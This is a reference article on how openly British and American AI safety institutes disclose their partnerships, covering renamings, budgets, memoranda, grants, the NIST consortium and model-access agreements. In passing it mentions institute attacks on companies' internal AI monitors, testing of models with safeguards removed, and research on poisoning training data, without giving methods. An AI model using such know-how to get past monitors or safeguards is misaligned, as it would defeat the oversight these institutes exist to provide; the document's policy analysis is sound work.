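# Transparency of government AI safety institutes' partnerships with outside researchers, companies and foreign governments

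## The institutes, their partners, and what disclosure means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches the risks they pose. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI systems and have no regulatory powers. Their core work is testing. Staff give a model tasks to find out whether it could, for example, help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They also test how hard it is to get past the safeguards its developer built in. Testing a model before the company releases it is usually called pre-deployment testing.

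*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government's founding document for the institute, said that governments could not make effective policy on AI without understanding it better. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a press release from the same month, gave the mission as preventing surprise. Ministers expected companies to release powerful models in 2024 whose capabilities might not be fully understood, and the institute's first task was to set up a way of testing them before launch. Ministers also wanted to stop AI developers "marking their own homework" on safety.

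A body without regulatory powers cannot order a company to hand over a model or fix one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts AI with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. AI companies in the United States have instead shared details of their models voluntarily. In 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked ministers whether they planned to give Britain's institute binding regulatory functions. The government replied, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

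### Names, parent departments and budgets

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, emphasised national security and crime and announced a new team on criminal misuse. In a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee, Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on matters such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

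Until 2026 the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Prime Minister broke up DSIT on 22 July 2026, and under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The government's web page, *AI Security Institute*, lists the Cabinet Office as the institute's parent department. On 30 November 2026 the institute's own website still named DSIT at the foot of the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which the institute's two directors briefed the Prime Minister on the growing risks from AI.

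The American body has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick complaining that national security had been used as cover for "censorship and regulations". By November 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

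"Super intelligence" in that title is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not the older term for a machine far cleverer than any human. An executive order of 29 September 2026 is titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page revised in November 2026, cites the order as the reason NASA is updating its communications. It is not clear whether the order also prompted the centre's new name.

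The centre's job has changed along with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of rival countries' systems. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is a little at odds with being a scientific partner of those governments' institutes. Who the centre reports to is also unsettled. It still belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It had no permanent director at the time.

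The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. British figures are consistent with that ratio. DSIT (2025) put the UK institute's allocation at £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the four years after that. £60 million is about $80 million at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026), which converted £120 million to $161 million. The gap may soon widen, because that £120 million was new money for the institute, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced it without giving the number of years it covers. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff at the American institute in 2024, while Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI*, an advertisement for one of the two top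 posts at the UK institute, gives a staff of about 200.

The British and American institutes belong to a group of national institutes founded in November 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The members are not all the same kind of body. The European Union's AI Office, for example, enforces a law covering the whole European AI market, so it has powers that the British and American institutes lack.

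### Why the institutes need outsiders

From here on, "partnership" means any standing arrangement under which an institute shares work, money, staff, models or information with a body outside its own government. The definition excludes work with the country's own police or intelligence services, however secret. The partners are companies, research groups and foreign counterparts, and an institute needs each for a different reason.

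Before a new model is released, only its developer can run it, so an institute can test it only if the developer agrees. Institutes still depend on developers after release, because ordinary customers get the finished product with its safeguards switched on and cannot see the systems behind it. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of the UK institute's posts, includes one from July 2026 on attacks its staff mounted against AI companies' internal monitors, work that outsiders could not do without the companies' invitation. The same list records agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs in February 2026 and Microsoft in May 2026.

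Research groups, which include university departments, non-profits and small specialist firms, have scarce skills that governments struggle to hire at civil service pay. The UK institute advertises technical jobs with a "technical talent allowance" on top of the base salary. It also pays outside researchers to work on its problems. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend, with £27 million from the institute and a coalition of other funders. Some projects involve more than one kind of partner. For example, a 2025 study of how attackers might corrupt a model's training data involved both Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

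Foreign counterparts matter because a model built in one country is soon used in most others. Sharing work also saves effort, which matters when one of the bodies has a budget of $10 million a year. In July 2026 the British and American bodies published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models. The UK institute has agreements or joint statements with the American centre (April 2024), Australia (May 2026) and Germany (June 2026), among others.

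Araujo and colleagues report that critics of the first institutes worried a productive relationship with industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. Readers of a test report therefore have some reason to ask what the tester owed the company, and the paperwork gives part of the answer.

### The legal forms of a partnership

The form of an agreement affects both what a court could enforce and what an outsider is likely to find.

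Institutes most often arrange access to models, and governments most often arrange to work together, through a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. An MoU is not normally legally binding, so an institute normally cannot sue a company that signs one and then withholds its next model. The parties largely decide how much to make public. Some governments post the full text, while others issue a press release, as the US institute did in August 2024 when it signed MoUs with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and that the institute planned to give the companies feedback on safety in close collaboration with its British partner. The release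 included neither text, and did not specify who could publish the results or how much notice of a new model the institute would get. British ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament before ratifying it, but this rule does not cover MoUs with other governments because they are not treaties.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a binding agreement under US law for joint research between a federal laboratory, such as NIST, and an outside party. Each party promises specified contributions to a specified piece of research, and the agreement sets out who owns any inventions. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay its partner, although the partner may pay the laboratory. No general rule requires the laboratory to publish the text. Agencies often announce a CRADA, and some publish a template that shows the standard terms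 but not the details of a particular agreement.

Partnerships are better documented when the institute spends public money on them. A contract commits a supplier to deliver something, such as a set of test questions or a week of expert labour, in return for payment. A grant commits the recipient to spend the money on an agreed project and report on it, but usually allows more freedom over the result. Britain and the United States both routinely publish the recipient, amount and a short description of government contracts and grants, with exceptions for security and commercial reasons. In Britain the buyer must normally also publish a copy of the contract itself if it is worth more than £5 million, but few contracts at an institute with a budget of £60 million are likely to be that large. The institute also has its own reasons to be open about grants, because it has to advertise for applicants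 and likes to publicise the winners.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) requires whoever receives information to keep it secret and use it only for stated purposes. A breach can lead to a claim for damages. Parties seldom publish the agreement and may treat even its existence as confidential. An NDA can also accompany any of the other forms of agreement. For example, an institute might publish a three-page memorandum with a developer while a separate, undisclosed NDA determines whether the institute's staff may ever describe what they found.

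Routine publication therefore covers partnerships that involve payment. A £200,000 grant to a university appears in public records with the recipient's name and the amount. If a company gives an institute free access to its most powerful unreleased model, the arrangement doesn't have to be recorded publicly, although it probably matters more to public safety than the grant. The public therefore learns about model access mostly from what the partners choose to disclose and from freedom of information requests, which are subject to legal exemptions.

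### Five questions of disclosure

"Transparency" is too loose a word for comparing these arrangements. A government can be open about one aspect of a partnership and silent about the rest, and both its defenders and its critics will then have a point. It helps to ask separately whether the public knows:

1. that the partnership exists;
2. what its terms are;
3. what the partners did;
4. what they found;
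5. what anyone decided as a result.

The list is a working tool made for this reference and has no legal standing. A disclosure can answer a question fully or only in part. The August 2024 announcement, for example, answers the first question fully and the second in part.

The most important terms of an agreement are often dull: how long it runs, whether money changes hands, who owns the results, and whether the company may read or edit a report before publication. A useful account of the testing would give the version of the model tested, how long the institute's staff had, and whether the company switched off any safeguards for them. A clean result is hard to interpret without those details, because two days with a locked-down product will turn up fewer problems than six weeks with full access. Findings and decisions need separate questions because findings don't determine decisions. A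 company may release a model even though the institute found a serious fault, and a minister may act on other grounds even if the institute found little.

The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a national institute announces a partnership with a developer called Harrow AI and posts the memorandum on its website. Under the memorandum, Harrow intends to offer the institute early access to its major models, the institute will send Harrow its findings in confidence, and either side may leave on thirty days' notice. Anyone who reads it can answer the first two questions. Nine months later, Harrow releases a new model and thanks its "government partners" in the launch notes, and the institute publishes nothing.

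Several histories fit those facts. The institute's staff may have spent six weeks on the model and found that it gave usable help with making a nerve agent, after which Harrow fixed the fault and launched. They may have had the model for two days and found the same fault, and Harrow may have launched without fixing it. Or Harrow may never have offered the model, since the memorandum was only a statement of intent and did not require it to. The public record is the same in each case, so even a careful reader of the memorandum cannot tell whether the partnership made the model safer.

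### Other audiences, and accountability

A government can disclose information to its legislature rather than directly to the public. Kyle's letter about the renaming and the written question in the House of Lords were small examples. Much of this reporting is public in Britain, but legislatures can also take evidence in private, which informs their members without informing the public.

Access for security-cleared reviewers is less public still. They can read the sensitive findings and tell a minister or a committee whether they are sound, but may not repeat them, so the public has to take the reviewers' word. The pool of eligible people is fairly small. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, the middle level of British vetting (Security Clearance) usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest (Developed Vetting) usually requires ten.

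Developers commonly publish safety documents with a new model, and these sometimes describe tests by outside bodies. The documents can be informative, and may at times be the only published account of a test, but the company decides what goes in them. In a parliamentary hearing transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), for example, Liam Byrne, a Member of Parliament, complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne did not name the evaluator.

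These channels are all different from accountability, though people often use the words interchangeably. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliamentary committee, an auditor or a professional body. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal penalties or informal ones, such as public humiliation.

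Publication alone provides little accountability unless a forum uses the information. An institute that posts a test report gives an account of sorts, but it may have no obligation to do so and can stop at any time. Posting the report doesn't give readers a way to question the institute. If the report reveals that a company ignored a warning, no particular person is responsible for deciding whether that was acceptable. Publication does help existing forums, because a committee that has read the findings asks better questions, and a newspaper can use them in damaging stories.

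The hearing that Byrne transcribed comes closer to what Bovens had in mind. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He read out parts of the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell, including their view, which they called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. Byrne then pressed him for more about the government's conversations with the AI companies, and about whether the companies would go along with the principles he had just set out. Burnham replied that the conversations had been direct and had included Anthropic, and that some in the industry now thought intervention was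 necessary.

The Prime Minister was the actor giving an account, a forum asked questions, and a document reached the public on the same day. The subject was the danger from AI in general, and neither the institute's directors nor the companies were answering for what they had done together under any agreement. In the United States, ABC News reports, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the country's centre had stopped publishing its test reports. Here a forum is questioning an institute's own conduct. Whether this amounts to accountability in Bovens's sense depends on whether the centre has to answer and what happens if it does not.

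In the invented case, the institute could also be accountable for the partnership without the public learning any more about it. A parliamentary committee could question the institute's director behind closed doors, hear exactly what happened with Harrow's model, and cut the institute's budget if the answers were poor. The public would still have answers to only two of the five questions. Harrow would be harder to hold accountable, because it gave access voluntarily and could withdraw on thirty days' notice if the committee made the experience unpleasant enough.

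## Research groups: who is chosen, who is paid, and what is published

When an institute pays a research group, how many records it leaves depends on how it chose the group. In a competitive grant round, the institute advertises a subject and a sum, researchers submit proposals, reviewers score them, and the institute announces the winners. In a direct award, the institute picks the recipient without a competition, which is quicker and can be reasonable if only one laboratory in the country can do the work. Institutes can award contracts to specialist testing firms either way.

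An institute can also work with a group without paying it. Joint papers are the most visible case because they name their authors and present their findings together. In early 2026 the UK institute (AISI) reported on work with Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. They found that recent models show their full hacking ability only if testers let them generate a great deal of text, which costs money. Staff secondments are less visible. A seconded researcher works at the institute temporarily but stays on the payroll of a university or company, and neither the British nor the American institute appears to publish a list of seconded researchers. In a consortium, many organisations sign similar agreements and contribute their own staff and data to shared projects.

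### The planned awards of 2023

A public dispute over how the American institute should choose its research partners began within days of its founding. On 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, NIST officials told House Science Committee staff that they intended to give two outside groups grants for AI safety research. A spokesperson for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, said there had been no apparent competition, no public posting and no notice of funding opportunity, the document federal agencies normally use to invite applications. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico story from that December, lawmakers grew more concerned when NIST did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

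On 14 December six members of the committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Lucas and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, both signed the letter. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the other four signatories, who were the Republican chairs and senior Democrats of the research and technology subcommittee and the investigations and oversight subcommittee.

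Their first complaint was about selection. They asked NIST to award the money transparently and to brief them on how it would choose recipients and use the funds. On 2 November, NIST had published an open invitation to join a research consortium attached to the institute in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Any organisation could apply to join the consortium, which was unpaid, but there was apparently no way to apply for the grants.

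The second complaint was about the quality of AI safety research. The six lawmakers wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not been revised in response to expert criticism, and that its researchers disagreed over basic definitions. They thought good tests of whether a language model is trustworthy might take years to develop, and they did not want NIST to rush. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* reported that they also hoped to avoid research being hidden by corporate secrecy. An open competition would have partly addressed both complaints, since reviewers would have had to compare the quality of the proposals.

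The lawmakers did not name the two groups. Politico identified one as RAND, a large American think tank, citing two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a big technology company. Nobody confirmed this on the record. Lucas's spokesperson would not confirm or deny it, and NIST would not say whether its officials had mentioned RAND on 2 November. The letter offers some indirect support, because a footnote cites a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of work without academic peer review.

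NIST told Politico that it was exploring options for a competitive process and had not made any decisions. It told Wired that it would respond to the letter through the appropriate channels. On 19 December it also asked the public for advice on how to evaluate AI models, but this request did not let anyone compete for a grant. Wired could not tell whether the letter had prompted the request.

Three years after the six lawmakers' letter, outsiders still cannot tell what became of the awards or whether the lawmakers got what they asked for. NIST does not seem to have announced a grant from the institute to RAND, or a decision to drop one, and the second group does not seem to have been publicly identified. RAND joined the consortium in February 2024, but that cannot have been the planned grant, because members sign cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory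 may not pay its partner. NIST may have dropped the grants after the letter, or funded the work another way. The complaint about closed selection therefore looks stronger now than the complaint about research standards.

### The consortium

Unlike the grants, the consortium started out open. NIST's Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited organisations to describe the role they would play and the expertise, data or models they would bring. NIST would choose among complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, and it promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Successful applicants had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), but NIST offered the template only to "qualifying applicants", so other readers could not see the terms.

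NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* reports more than 600 letters of interest by the January 2024 deadline. The following month, NIST (2024) published a list of the consortium's first members, which numbered more than 200. They included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, several banks, dozens of universities, the New York Public Library and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids. One non-profit, Humane Intelligence, appears on the list twice, apparently by mistake.

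Membership later passed 280, and the members first met in person in December 2024. It is much harder to establish what they did. When the consortium resurfaced in 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had never publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

The terms of membership changed with the administration. Smith (2025), drawing on reporting by Wired, describes new instructions to the institute's research partners in early 2025 that prioritized "reducing ideological bias". NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to have. Smith thought this short-sighted. The new terms applied to several hundred public partnerships, and much of the public learned of them from Wired.

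On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and called for new members. It set up six task groups, whose subjects include draft standards for testing, templates for documenting AI systems, and the reliability of language models in intelligence analysis. A group on chemical and biological security restarted after a break. Two months later, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said the consortium's activities were expected to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that it had done little for some time.

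The FAQs also cover what members may say in public. Under the amended CRADA, a member may repost NIST's announcements and publish one prescribed paragraph about the consortium, to the effect that the member is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science. It must send NIST the draft of any opinion article, presumably any about the consortium, for clearance. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" over statements that go further.

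Some control of this kind is normal, because companies like to present any link with a government laboratory as an endorsement, which is why the set paragraph includes a disclaimer that NIST doesn't endorse anyone's product. As worded, though, the rule would also stop a university from complaining in public that its task group had achieved nothing. If members can't describe the work and NIST doesn't, outsiders will learn about it only when a draft standard or test method appears, which falls far short of the 2023 promise.

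NIST does still publish the names. The list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has about 190 entries, a few of them duplicates, although the agency was still using the figure of more than 280 in May. Existing members had to sign the amendment to stay, which may explain some of the fall. A comparison with the first list shows who has come and gone:

| On the February 2024 list only | On the October 2026 list only | On both lists |
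|---|---|---|
| Electronic Privacy Information Center | Boeing | Anthropic |
| AFL-CIO Technology Institute | Lockheed Martin | RAND |
| UnidosUS | MITRE | METR |
| Hugging Face | SpaceXAI | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Princeton University | Gray Swan Security | National Fair Housing Alliance |

The examples suggest a drift from advocacy groups towards defence contractors, although Black in AI joined and Queer in AI stayed. The list does not include dates or reasons for joining or leaving. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, may have objected to the new terms or may just have failed to return a form.

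NIST holds more detailed information about who takes part in the consortium than it publishes. According to the FAQs, a member's CRADA must name every individual who takes part, including those who help informally or briefly. The public list names only organisations, so a reader can learn that a university belongs to the consortium but not which of its professors are helping to write the tests or who else pays them.

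### British grants and the Alignment Project

The UK institute has run its main grant programmes as open competitions. In October 2024 it invited researchers in universities, industry and civil society to apply for up to £200,000 each for work on systemic AI safety, which deals with the effects of AI on the institutions and services that come to depend on it rather than the faults of a single model. The institute announced 20 winners in April 2025, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

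The Alignment Project is much bigger. Its first cohort, announced in February 2026, had 60 projects. The fund has raised £27 million in total, so the average grant was at most £450,000, and lower if the fund kept some money for later rounds.

Some of the money comes from companies whose products the research is supposed to make safer. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund when it opened in July 2025, alongside public and philanthropic funders, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in 2026. There is a good case for company funding, because companies that profit from AI should arguably help pay for research on its dangers, and a fund run by a government body puts some distance between the company and the researcher.

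This distance may not be enough to prevent company funding from influencing research. A researcher who hopes for a second grant, or for access to a company's unreleased models, has a reason to soften criticism of that company. Funding could also affect which topics are studied. Companies benefit from methods for making their models follow instructions, but would be less likely to welcome evidence that a whole class of models is too dangerous to sell. Publishing the funders' names lets readers take some account of possible bias. Readers could judge it better if they also knew how much each company gave and whether any company saw the applications or helped choose the winners.

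The UK institute also supports work outside these two rounds. In 2024 it funded Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their field. That November it offered bounties for new tests of dangerous capabilities. Ministers don't usually issue press releases about smaller arrangements like these, and readers have to look for the sums in the public registers.

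### What the registers add

A list of grant winners leaves out the applicants who were rejected. Institutes have decent reasons to keep those names private, since a rejected proposal may contain ideas that the applicant still hopes to use and a public rejection can harm a young researcher. These reasons don't apply to totals, so an institute could publish how many proposals came from universities, non-profits and companies, and how many of each succeeded. Institutes also often omit reviewers' outside interests. Contracts with testing firms don't belong on a list of grants, so readers have to find them elsewhere.

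UK government departments publish monthly files of their payments above £25,000 and post contract notices on the government website Find a Tender. A department that wants to give a larger contract to a chosen supplier without competition must normally first publish a notice giving its reasons. The UK institute is hard to find in these records because it is part of a department and not a separate legal body, so the listed buyer is likely to be DSIT until July 2026 and the Cabinet Office after that. An entry in a spending file may give only the supplier's name, a date, an amount and a phrase such as "professional services", which doesn't show whether the supplier wrote test questions or maintained the website.

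USAspending.gov is the official American register of federal awards, and several commercial sites also offer searchable records. HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center* lists award 60NANB24D231, under which NIST committed $6,000,000 to Carnegie Mellon University for a centre on testing AI systems, to run from 1 October 2024 to 1 October 2026. All the money was federal, and the university planned to pass none of it on to other groups. The promised work included a practical classification of threats to large language models and a set of attacks for testing new ones.

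NIST had already announced the $6 million, but the register also gives the award number, the exact dates and the name of the funding programme, which would help someone write a precise freedom of information request.

NIST funded the Carnegie Mellon centre through its Measurement Science and Engineering grants, a programme that also covers neutron research and greenhouse gases. The award entry does not record whether any other university bid for the centre or knew that NIST wanted one. An agency can meet the formal requirement for a funding notice with a general call of this kind and still have a particular recipient in mind. The entry does not indicate that this happened with Carnegie Mellon, but it does not rule it out, so it would not reassure the House members who wrote the 2023 letter.

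The entry was last updated on 4 October 2024, three days after the work began, so it is also a poor guide to results. It still lists the project as ongoing, although the end date has passed. It doesn't specify whether the US AI Safety Institute, rather than NIST in general, had any part in the award.

The same doubt about selection applies to a larger award. King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit that does research on national security. That is twice the American centre's own annual budget. MITRE may well have been the best candidate, but the winner's name and the amount aren't enough to show that, and the reasons for a choice matter more as the sums grow.

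### Conflicts of interest

Spending registers record what a group receives from the government. Conflicts of interest usually come from its other income, which the registers leave out.

RAND is again the best-documented example. In 2023 it received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy was a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has put great weight on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics told Politico that the movement exaggerated those risks, and that its ties to leading AI companies suggested an effort to hold back their competitors or to distract regulators from AI's existing harms. The story contained little evidence for these suspicions about motive beyond the funding and personal connections.

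In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz objected to Matheny's seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and asked RAND to identify every federal grant or contract related to AI or misinformation that it had received since January 2021.

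The letter is strongly partisan and unreliable in places. Cruz described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies, but most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Anthropic, Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, nine months before Cruz wrote, to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work. The letter is more useful as a test of how much the registers disclose. It cites USAspending records for two contracts between RAND and the Department of Homeland Security, and describes the second, from June 2022, as sole-source, meaning awarded without competition. Cruz, a senior senator, had those records and still thought he needed to ask RAND for a complete list.

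Cruz also raised the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which uses money from Open Philanthropy to place AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks. Matheny sat on its board. Such a placement resembles a secondment in which a third party pays the salary. If the government pays nothing, the placement will not appear in a spending register, however influential the person becomes.

Testing firms face commercial conflicts of interest. Irregular works with the UK institute, belongs to the NIST consortium and has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because few firms can do this work and AI developers are natural customers for it. Medical journals have long handled a similar problem by requiring authors to declare who else pays them. An institute could add the same declaration to its lists of partners with very little effort, but neither the consortium's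 member lists nor the register entry for Carnegie Mellon has one.

### Answers to the five questions

For research partners, the answers vary with the form of the partnership:

| Does the public know... | Competitive grants | Contracts and direct awards | The NIST consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| that it exists? | Yes, from lists of winners | Usually, after a search | Yes for organisations, no for individuals |
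| its terms? | Subject and maximum sum | Value and dates, sometimes the reason for having no competition | In part, from notices and FAQs |
| what the partners did? | In outline | Often only a short description | Barely |
| what they found? | Often, once papers appear | Only if the institute or supplier publishes | Very little so far |
| what anyone decided as a result? | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |

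The last row is the weakest partly because research changes decisions slowly and indirectly. Outsiders can occasionally trace part of that influence. In mid-2026, some months after its work with Irregular, the UK institute published a further study of the limits that standard tests place on how much computing power an AI agent may use. It found that raising those limits changed both the ability testers measured and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A reader can therefore trace an idea from a joint project with a private firm to the institute's published views on testing. The reader would need other kinds of records to find out whether the idea led any company to delay a model or any minister to change a policy.

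## Companies: agreements that give institutes access to models

A company that agrees to let an institute test an unreleased model has to decide which version to provide. Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so the version that government staff test may differ from the one customers get. A finished product will also normally refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, so testers need a version with its safeguards weakened or removed to find out whether the underlying model can.

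Developers frequently give CAISI, the American centre, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute in-depth access, including private tools and details of the safeguards.

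The earlier an institute gets access to a model, the more its findings can change. A company that learns of a fault a month before launch can retrain the model or add a filter, but one that learns the day before can only delay the launch or go ahead. Even a month may be too late for some dangers. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, when a company may not yet consider a model ready for outsiders.

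Institute staff usually run the tests themselves, either by connecting to the company's computers or on government machines. The location matters because a company that hosts the model could see the testers' questions, and some questions about weapons are secret. The American agreements allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies may take part.

After the tests, the institute reports to the company so that the company can fix any faults. They also have to agree on what each may publish. A company might want to read the institute's report in draft, remove trade secrets or delay publication until after launch. The institute might want to stop the company from quoting one flattering result in an advertisement. Neither country has disclosed its agreements' terms on these points.

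### The American agreements

The United States has announced agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first, signing memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The planned work included research on how to measure and reduce risks, and NIST linked it to voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the Biden administration.

On 5 May 2026 the same body, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI would assess their models before and after release and carry out "targeted research". NIST added that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, but it did not list the evaluations. It also did not give the legal form of the new agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are memoranda like those of 2024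 or binding research agreements.

NIST also disclosed, in one sentence of the May announcement, that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk took this to mean the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which is the natural reading. NIST did not say when CAISI renegotiated the agreements or which terms changed.

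In its 2024 announcement, NIST emphasised safety improvements and planned to give the companies feedback in collaboration with the British institute. In its 2026 announcement, it emphasised national security and international competition in AI, and did not mention the British institute. The new terms may have dropped the British role, but the two institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 two months later, and a press office under a new administration would probably have changed the emphasis anyway. Without the texts of the agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether the terms changed or only the presentation did.

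Neither the government nor any of the five companies appears to have published the full text of an American agreement, whether original or renegotiated. No copy seems to have been released through a freedom of information request either.

### The missing announcement

The government took the May announcement down within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that the link led to an error message by Monday 11 May and later to CAISI's general website. The reason for the removal was unclear, and spokespeople for the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions.

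The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* links the removal to a three-way fight over AI policy between the Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and pro-industry factions, during which Trump scrapped an executive order on AI at the last minute. Someone in a rival camp may have objected to the Commerce Department presenting itself as the industry's tester. But the evidence for this is circumstantial, and a more ordinary cause, such as a press release issued without clearance, would fit the facts equally well.

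The government does not seem to have restored the page or explained its removal. The public lost little information, because stored copies and news stories preserve the text. Taking down a page also doesn't cancel an agreement, and the administration remained interested in testing. In August the White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Still, the missing page was probably the fullest official account of how the centre's access agreements work, and officials could withdraw it because they had published it voluntarily.

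### The British memoranda

DSIT, which then housed the UK institute, published the full text of memoranda with three developers in 2025. All three deal mainly with economic growth and public services, and a small part of each concerns the institute.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has a single clause on the institute. Under this clause, the two sides will continue their research into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems through Anthropic's existing partnership with the institute. The memorandum does not mention access to models.

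DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which followed in July, is more ambitious but less definite. The two sides will collaborate to understand and reduce security risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute, as well as joint safety research, but OpenAI is not required to do either.

Both texts refer to partnerships the institute already had with the companies, so some earlier arrangement must have governed the testing. Its terms do not appear to be public.

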